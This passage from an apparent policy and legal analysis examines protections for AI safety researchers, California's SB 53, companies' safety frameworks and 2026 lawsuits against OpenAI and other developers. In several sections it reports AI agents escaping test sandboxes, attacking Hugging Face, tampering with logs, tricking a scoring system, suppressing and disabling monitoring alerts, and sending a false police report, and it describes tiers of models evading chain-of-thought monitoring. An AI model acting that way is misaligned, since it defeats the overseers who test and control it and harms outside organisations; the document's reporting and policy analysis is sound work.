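She also faces a 20% chance of losing her account, which would cost her $10,000 in delayed work, and a 3% chance of a legal dispute costing $100,000. Write *c* for credit, *q* for the chance of a fix, *v* for its value to her, *w* for the cost of the work, and *p* and *L* for the chance and cost of each reprisal. She should run the test if:

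c + qv − w − (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂) > 0

With no protection, the researcher would lose $2,000 by testing the chatbot (4,000 + 1,500 − 2,500 − (2,000 + 3,000) = −2,000), so she doesn't test it. But a fix would spare the public $200,000 in harm, so her test would have been worth 30% of that, or $60,000, to everyone else.

Suppose that a technical safe harbor cuts a researcher's chance of losing her account to 5%, a legal safe harbor cuts the chance of a dispute to 0.3%, and a duty to answer raises the chance of a fix to 60%. Reporting anonymously removes three quarters of her expected harm from reprisal, but she gets no credit.

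| Protection (invented figures) | Expected cost of reprisal | Her net gain | Does she test? | Expected public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | −$2,000 | No | $0 |
| Anonymity | $1,250 | −$2,250 | No | $0 |
| Duty to answer | $5,000 | −$500 | No | $0 |
| Technical safe harbor | $3,500 | −$500 | No | $0 |
| Legal safe harbor | $2,300 | $700 | Yes | $60,000 |
| Both safe harbors | $800 | $2,200 | Yes | $60,000 |
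| Both, and a duty to answer | $800 | $3,700 | Yes | $120,000 |

Anonymity makes her slightly worse off because most of what she gains is credit. Someone who didn't need credit, such as an engineer with a secure job elsewhere, might prefer anonymity to either safe harbor. The duty to answer has little effect on whether she tests, but it doubles the public benefit if she does.

The legal safe harbor does best in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If losing her account would ruin a doctoral thesis and cost her $30,000, she would need both safe harbors for the test to be worthwhile.

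### What protection can cost

The example leaves out the harm that protected channels might do. For example, they might attract false or tactical complaints. Suppose the company gets ten worthless reports for every useful one, and each worthless report costs $1,500 in staff time. The total of $15,000 is well below the $60,000 benefit, but a small organisation might not be able to afford it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many poor reports, many of them written with AI. But they had been paying for reports, and a promise not to sue gives people much less reason to invent one.

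Tactical complaints are harder to filter out because they may be true. A rival could pay for a careful comparison of OpenAI's framework with the company's conduct, and readers could still check every sentence. It is reasonable to ask complainants to disclose who funds them, but less reasonable to remove protection from a correct report because a competitor benefits from it.

Hazardous information is a more serious concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks. In the example, suppose each useful report comes with a 1% chance that somebody posing as a researcher uses an exempt account to cause $10 million of damage. The expected cost is $100,000, more than the benefit of the report. But this risk comes almost entirely from the technical safe harbor. A company that promises not to sue can leave all its filters on and still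 report criminals to the police. This is a good reason to offer legal protection widely but give exempt accounts only to people whom a trusted institution has checked.

The report may also be dangerous. A central body that received every unfixed jailbreak would be an attractive target for thieves. Sending evidence can be a crime, since possessing sexual images of children is generally illegal whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey included instructions for people filing reports on how to handle such material.

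Companies also fear that secrets will reach their rivals. This objection is weak for most jailbreaks, because the researcher has seen only what any customer could see, and rivals with the same flaw ought to know about it. It is much stronger for evaluators who have seen training methods or internal code. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the tension between letting in more researchers and ensuring they all follow the disclosure rules, and say the counterarguments need more empirical study.

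A channel can also make it too easy for a company to ignore a problem. The company can thank the researcher, classify the problem as minor and do nothing, while a non-disclosure agreement prevents anyone else from finding out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help people who sue the developer, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish how they grade severity and let an independent expert hear appeals. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish figures on how long fixes take. If a channel doesn't at least set a deadline for publication, a researcher may do more good by going to a journalist.

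### What three kinds of challenger need

A critic who works only from published texts doesn't risk losing an account or leaking secrets. The blogger who caught xAI exceeding its own limit on dishonest answers used two public documents and some arithmetic, and a safe harbor would have had little effect on the decision to publish. These critics mainly need an answer from the company, such as a reasoned reply from a named person within 30 days. Anti-SLAPP laws may help if the company sues them for what they wrote, but they would have to fight a subpoena under the ordinary rules. Courts could make this easier by requiring a company to show that it can't get the same information from the opposing party in its lawsuit, and by giving extra protection to conversations with confidential sources.

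A tester has the strongest claim to a safe harbor when the testing itself breaks the developer's terms of service. She needs legal protection, a way to recover a suspended account, and someone other than the developer to decide whether she followed the safe harbor's rules. She also needs permission to publish after a fixed period, because the company could otherwise protect her without fixing the flaw. She might leave out the prompts if the subject is biological weapons.

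A safe harbor for testing adds little for an evaluator with confidential evidence, because it already has permission to test. But its contract restricts what it may reveal, and the developer may not invite it back. A general right to publish would be too broad, since the evidence might help a thief copy a model. A narrower right to report serious dangers to a public authority would avoid most of that problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to allow reports like these, as well as warnings to other affected developers.

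The trade secret law that protects employees' confidential reports to officials also covers an evaluator's staff. But it doesn't protect reports of dangers that involve no suspected legal violation, and it doesn't stop the developer from ending the evaluator's contract.

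## What changes when a law makes companies follow their own frameworks?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Critics who think a company has broken its own rules can now ask the state attorney general to seek a penalty. However, they have to persuade the attorney general to act, and the company may have worded its rules to make penalties less likely.

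### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires a framework only from large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models must still publish basic information about each release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets penalties only for large developers.

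Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must address all ten, but it largely decides what to say about each. If it wrote that it consults outside assessors only when it sees fit, the law would hold it only to that.

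The framework comes with several recurring duties:

- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
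- At least once a year, it must review the framework.
- Within 30 days of a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification.

The 30-day rule lets a company change its framework first and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day that version takes effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The law also doesn't require a list of changes, so a company could probably justify twenty changes in one general paragraph. Developers already leave out many changes when they describe their updates.

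SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Even so, a spokesperson who tells a journalist that the company followed its framework now takes a legal risk.

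A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general may sue for it. For the smallest company that must have a framework, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone will rarely stop a release. SB 53 does not make clear what counts as one violation. If a company omitted four required ratings from each of three releases, the state might count three violations or twelve.

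### Can the public report a problem to the state?

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. It doesn't have to reply, investigate or tell the attorney general.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming anyone. A report from the public that the office never reviewed would not appear in the summary.

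SB 53 counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

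A missing risk rating is none of these, so the Midas Project could not use this route for its September complaint. Even the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. It injured nobody, as far as is known, but OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs and trick a scoring system. Because they did so in a test of hacking, not deception, the state could argue that the attack meets the fourth definition, if it could also show that the agents' behaviour revealed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report the attack, but the public has no right to know whether it did.

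The narrow definition also limits what the state learns. In its November lawsuit, California alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80-plus incidents to anyone.

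The attorney general's online reporting form is more flexible. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California attorney general invited anyone with information about the Hugging Face incident, or similar incidents and risks, to use it. His office repeated the invitation when it sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A watchdog could presumably also complain to the office about a company that didn't follow its framework, since the attorney general enforces the duty to do so, but SB 53 doesn't entitle the watchdog to an answer.

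### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project's September complaint covers the releases of GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the Frontier Governance Framework committed OpenAI to assess each new model for risks from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI published no tiers for any of the three models.

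OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach exploratory. It also says OpenAI publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", which is not quite a promise to publish a tier. OpenAI therefore has a decent defence against the claim that it broke its framework simply by leaving tiers out of its reports.

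The complaint looks stronger when the framework is read with the duty to publish transparency reports. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and its results when it released the model. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework. Forlini found no section on any of the four categories in the system cards. OpenAI could reply that it covered loss of control under other headings, but it has publicly said little more than that it is confident it complied and that its two frameworks fit together.

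The omission matters less for hacking, because readers can work out the missing tier. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words as Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework. Readers can't do this for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model is so capable and stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. The attack on Hugging Face gives outsiders good reason to ask which description is closer to Astra.

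OpenAI may have a separate defence for GPT-5.6 preview. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by sharing it with others mainly for them to evaluate. Whether the preview qualifies depends on who received it and why. This defence would be much harder to use for Astra, which OpenAI launched as a product.

The Midas Project has few formal options and can't sue for the penalty. It could ask OpenAI which loss-of-control tier Astra belongs in, since every transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but OpenAI wouldn't have to reply. It could also send its analysis to the attorney general. The most useful evidence would probably come from an employee who knew whether OpenAI had done the assessment, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report a suspected violation to the attorney general's office.

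The state has acted against OpenAI since the complaint, but apparently not over the missing tiers. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. But the subpoena he served on 30 September concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks. The same day, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

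California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions only those, although the allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" sounds like a claim under SB 53. The state may have relied on the older laws because they let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework. The state does not appear to have announced any finding about the tiers by the end of November.

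### Why companies keep two documents

The Astra dispute arose partly because OpenAI has two frameworks and assessed the model under its Preparedness Framework, which it had not designated for SB 53. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has two frameworks, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

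Developers have good reasons to keep some safety work out of the compliance document that SB 53 requires. The law has its own definition of catastrophic risk and applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a developer may want to track dangers that fall outside those limits. If it had to put every new idea in the compliance document, it would risk a penalty each time one didn't work.

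When a law makes companies follow their own frameworks, a company can keep its most demanding promises in a separate document that it doesn't treat as legally binding. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, for instance, is in its Preparedness Framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but that framework only describes the tiers and gives examples of them, without tying any particular safeguard to a tier.

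The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate compliance document. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the disputed rule was not part of its legal framework.

The state could answer in two ways. First, SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. Second, the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it wasn't, it could violate SB 53 even while following its compliance document. Neither argument appears to have been tested in court.

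Using one document for several laws can also create duties that a company didn't intend. The EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not. OpenAI wrote one public document for both, and SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". California could therefore try to enforce a commitment that OpenAI made mainly for Europe. This gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to keep the manipulation section vague, and manipulation is the only category without tiers. OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand.

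### Does legal force make companies promise less?

When frameworks were voluntary, a company could win goodwill with an ambitious promise and risked little more than embarrassment by breaking it. Under SB 53, breaking a specific promise can be a violation, whereas vague promises are very hard to break. The law also does not reward a company for promising more than the law requires. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to remove numbers, deadlines and unconditional duties from its framework.

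Some companies show signs of writing frameworks that are hard to violate. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a sentence it could hardly violate. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonest answers five months after SB 53 took effect.

But it is hard to show that the law caused these choices. xAI had already exceeded its limit by a wide margin, which was reason enough to drop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all weakened commitments before 2026, at a time when nobody could fine them for breaking one. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause soon after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons it gave were about measurement and competitors. Companies evidently loosen their rules without a legal threat, although one might make them do it more often.

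Supporters of limited duties can reply that a modest rule is better than none. Before 2026, a company could sign the Seoul commitments and publish no framework, or miss its own deadline for publishing one, as xAI did, and face only criticism. In California, a large developer could now face a penalty for either.

The law also creates evidence. A company must describe and justify any redaction in the documents it publishes under SB 53, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare what the company told the public with what it knew. In the Astra dispute, the Midas Project could point to a missing summary only because SB 53 requires one. Without that rule, OpenAI could have left loss of control out of its system cards without breaking a legal duty.

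A company still has some control over when it must produce this evidence. SB 53 requires each developer to issue a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification counts as substantial. Google could therefore argue that, under its own test, the disputed update to Deep Think didn't qualify.

The reply is convincing about companies' documents but less convincing about their conduct. SB 53 makes it risky for a large developer to have no rules or to lie about following them, but it does little to make the rules demanding. The Midas Project complains that companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". Legislators could reduce the incentive to write vague rules by setting some of the required content, for example by requiring developers to publish a rating for loss of control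 with every release.

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed, although OpenAI's Jason Kwon has denied that the company opposed it. A stricter law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, which is one reason a company might prefer it to a stricter framework of its own.

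### Rules in New York, Illinois and the EU

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that state bills and international schemes largely agree that developers should have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks, and reduce those risks. The bills and schemes differ more in which models and dangers they cover, and in whether anyone independent has to check the work.

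| Rules | Status | Main differences from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It has no whistleblower protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026, with audits from 2028 | Developers must have an independent audit every year |
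| EU code of practice | Published in 2025. Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding | It covers more models and more kinds of harm. Signatories must keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework and any updates |

Illinois made the largest addition by requiring independent evaluations. New York's bill originally required them too, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers in New York and California must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

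An auditor with good access could settle a question like the one about Astra by finding out whether OpenAI had assessed loss of control and what it concluded. But there may not be enough qualified auditors, or agreed methods for them to use. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the most important requirements in a federal plan OpenAI proposed in June 2026, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Illinois has until 2028, though the institute expects the groundwork to take years. Before that groundwork is finished, an audit could still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

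The EU's approach helps its regulator more than the public. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller framework it keeps under the code. The AI Office can compare OpenAI's conduct with the full text, while a watchdog has only the summary. The code's changelog duty is stricter than California's 30-day rule because a signatory must explain how its framework changed, as well as why. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications for material updates within 30 days, and readers in California can use that changelog too.

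The EU also expects developers to keep their assessments current after release. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, though it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

### Could federal law override the states?

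Congress could end SB 53's requirement that companies publish and follow a framework, because the law does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

The Trump administration then tried another approach, a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace burdensome state AI laws. Its position softened a little after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The administration considered requiring some form of government review before models were released, but the order it issued in June, according to CSIS, created only a voluntary scheme for early government access.

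None of this had displaced SB 53 by the end of November 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the statute was invalid. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, had not passed. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In September he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate the largest models. These positions are consistent if he wants federal rules that leave states free to go further.

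OpenAI has also called for national rules, writing in its June proposal that society should decide how to manage these risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". A federal law with independent audits could help outsiders more than SB 53 does. But under a federal law that removed state duties without replacing them, critics could only point to a company's broken promise and use older laws.

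SB 53 already has a way to avoid duplicate state and federal reporting while keeping the state's power to enforce. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it would still violate SB 53.

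## Can a safety promise be enforced in court?

Businesses could face legal action for misleading the public long before California required AI companies to follow their frameworks. A voluntary safety statement can lead to liability if a company makes it publicly and someone finds evidence that it was untrue or that the company didn't honour it. A person with the right to sue can then do so under a law against deceptive or unfair business practices.

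Between June and November 2026, at least twelve American states and four nonprofits sued OpenAI under laws of this kind. By the end of November, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of their claims.

### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy the commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

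1. It involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can also challenge a practice as unfair, which is a separate test that doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

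California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive them. Breaking almost any other law in the course of business is "unlawful" under the UCL, so a plaintiff can base a UCL claim on a violation of another statute. Courts have used several tests for "unfair", and a common one weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

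| | Section 5 of the FTC Act | California's UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Only the FTC | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and anyone who has lost money or property because of the practice |
| What a company may have to do | Stop the practice and accept conditions on its future conduct, often for 20 years | Stop the practice and return money or property it took through the practice |
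| Penalties | Usually none for a first violation, but large ones for breaking an earlier order | Up to $2,500 per violation, if a public official sues |

An FTC order can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Most states have consumer protection laws similar to Section 5, and their attorneys general can usually seek penalties without a prior order.

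Materiality may be the main obstacle to enforcing a safety framework under these laws, because a person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has probably never heard of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about health or safety are material, but a company could reply that it wrote its framework for regulators and experts, not customers.

California consumer law might apply to an AI company's public statements about safety. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the activist Marc Kasky had sued Nike over statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of them made in press releases and letters to universities. The state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that consumer law could apply to these statements, even though they were part of a public debate, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to protect its sales.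 Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. An AI company's blog post about how it tests its models looks fairly similar to Nike's statements.

### Why a broken promise may not be deceptive

Suppose a company says it monitors every test of its models and will stop training if a model becomes too dangerous. The first claim is about what the company does now, so it was false when the company made it if the logs show that nobody was monitoring half the tests.

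If a company promises to stop training a dangerous model and later carries on, it has broken the promise, but it may have been sincere when it made it. To show deception, a plaintiff would usually need evidence that the promise was misleading when it was made, for example because executives never meant to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking they could. That evidence is mostly in internal messages. A company that reserved the right to revise its framework can also argue that readers knew the promise might change.

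This distinction would have mattered in critics' disputes with AI companies. Anthropic's old promise to pause was one of the strongest in the industry, but a lawsuit over its withdrawal would probably fail because Anthropic withdrew it openly and there is no public evidence that the promise was insincere in 2023. Google's assurance that further evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch is a weaker promise but much easier to test, because it depends on whether Google had those results.

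xAI broke the clearest promise, yet it might be hard to sue for deception. It published the 71.9% dishonesty rate itself, so nobody who read the model card would have been misled about how the model behaved. A customer who had seen only the framework would have a better argument.

Taking a dispute to court could also change who decides what a rule means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's reading of its own framework prevailed. Under consumer law, a judge or jury would ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, and that standard might favour the critics.

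Companies can't always escape a promise by rewriting it. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information. It then rented the information to marketers and revised its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the original claims were false and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled. But its customers had handed over their data under the old terms, whereas most people who might benefit from an AI company's promise to pause have given the company nothing in return.

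### What the plaintiffs object to

The suits of 2026 differ in how much they depend on what the companies said.

| Suit | Safety statements in dispute | Other conduct in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June | ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Negligence, defective design and public nuisance |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | ChatGPT is safe, suitable for teenagers and subject to human oversight | Addictive design, poor age checks and unlicensed professional advice |
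| Four nonprofits against five developers, 12 November | None central to the case | Developing dangerous systems that the companies can't reliably control |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | OpenAI tests its models in secure conditions with close monitoring | Unsafe testing and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |

None of these suits seems to rest mainly on a breach of a published safety framework. California's comes closest.

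### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. The alleged statements describe what OpenAI was already doing, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise about the future.

The state's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face and the weeks before it, when OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint doesn't specify which. The difference matters less under the UCL, which an honest but misleading assurance can still violate, than under SB 53, which excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

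According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still need to show that this weakness existed when OpenAI gave its earlier assurances and made them misleading, because a failure discovered in October doesn't show that earlier statements were false.

Another allegation is that OpenAI didn't comply with its own internal policies. If those policies include the Preparedness Framework, a court might have to decide whether the company followed it. If they are private procedures, breaking them would not by itself deceive the public, unless OpenAI had said it followed them.

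The state's second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California must show harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and that the state argues the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could therefore defeat the deception claim and still lose on public nuisance.

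California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits it lost control of agents during testing, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

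OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out doesn't answer the deception claim, because other labs' problems don't show that OpenAI described its own testing accurately. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. That effort could affect what the court orders, because a judge may see less need to impose safeguards the company has already adopted.

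### Suits over ChatGPT's safety

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, begins its complaint by quoting the company's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and replying "Not so", according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. The other states mostly complain about ChatGPT as a product. Florida alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. According to IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state makes four claims of deceptive or unfair practices, one of fraudulent misrepresentation, and five concerning negligence, product liability and public nuisance.

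In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* uses Arizona's five counts as a guide to the other suits. Three counts allege deception. The first concerns false statements about safety, and the second OpenAI's failure to disclose design features that foster dependence. The third alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test sandboxes and hid the resulting hacks from consumers. The other two counts allege that the product was unfair because it was addictive and inadequately tested, and because it gave unreliable medical, legal and accounting advice.

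OpenAI made some of the disputed statements outside its marketing. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that Arizona objects to ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store. The state treats the rating as a claim about how often the product shows users sex, violence or drug references.

Idaho's argument could matter more for safety frameworks. Its attorney general says OpenAI misled people into believing it was "a responsible actor", which led them to trust and use ChatGPT more and so increased OpenAI's revenue (quoted in Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). If a court accepts that a general reputation for responsibility affects what consumers do, a plaintiff could argue that a safety framework is material because it helped build that reputation. But a court may find this link too weak, since hardly any consumers read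 the frameworks.

The states want civil penalties and court orders to stop misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), and some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. Arkansas also wants the court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. Pusateri replied that "no system is perfect" and that OpenAI would keep improving its protections.

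Texas brought a similar suit in October. OpenAI answered that it had worked with experts to reduce risks and wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

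In September, Florida asked for a pretrial order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards, citing Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes the state's brief, which says the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But calling for an industry-wide slowdown is different from agreeing that a court should restrain OpenAI alone. OpenAI pointed out that it had already paused training of its most capable models, according to Fox 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

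The request was still pending in mid-November. A federal judge had earlier returned Florida's suit to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

### Can nonprofits sue?

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The four nonprofits want a court order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures can catch up. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites incidents such as AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to Philadelphia's police.

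The nonprofit groups also quote the companies' warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Unlike the states, they don't accuse the companies of hiding the danger, and they write that the defendants "have been frank" about it and "are not wrong". Their case therefore depends on whether the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, not on whether a safety promise was false. They argue that this conduct creates a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

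Meta declined to comment on the suit. The other companies had not replied when CBS News published *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

The nonprofits must first show that they have standing. Since 2004, when California voters tightened the UCL, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. Kasky would probably fail this test today, because he sued Nike on behalf of the public without claiming that he had lost anything. The four nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms each company's models could cause, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

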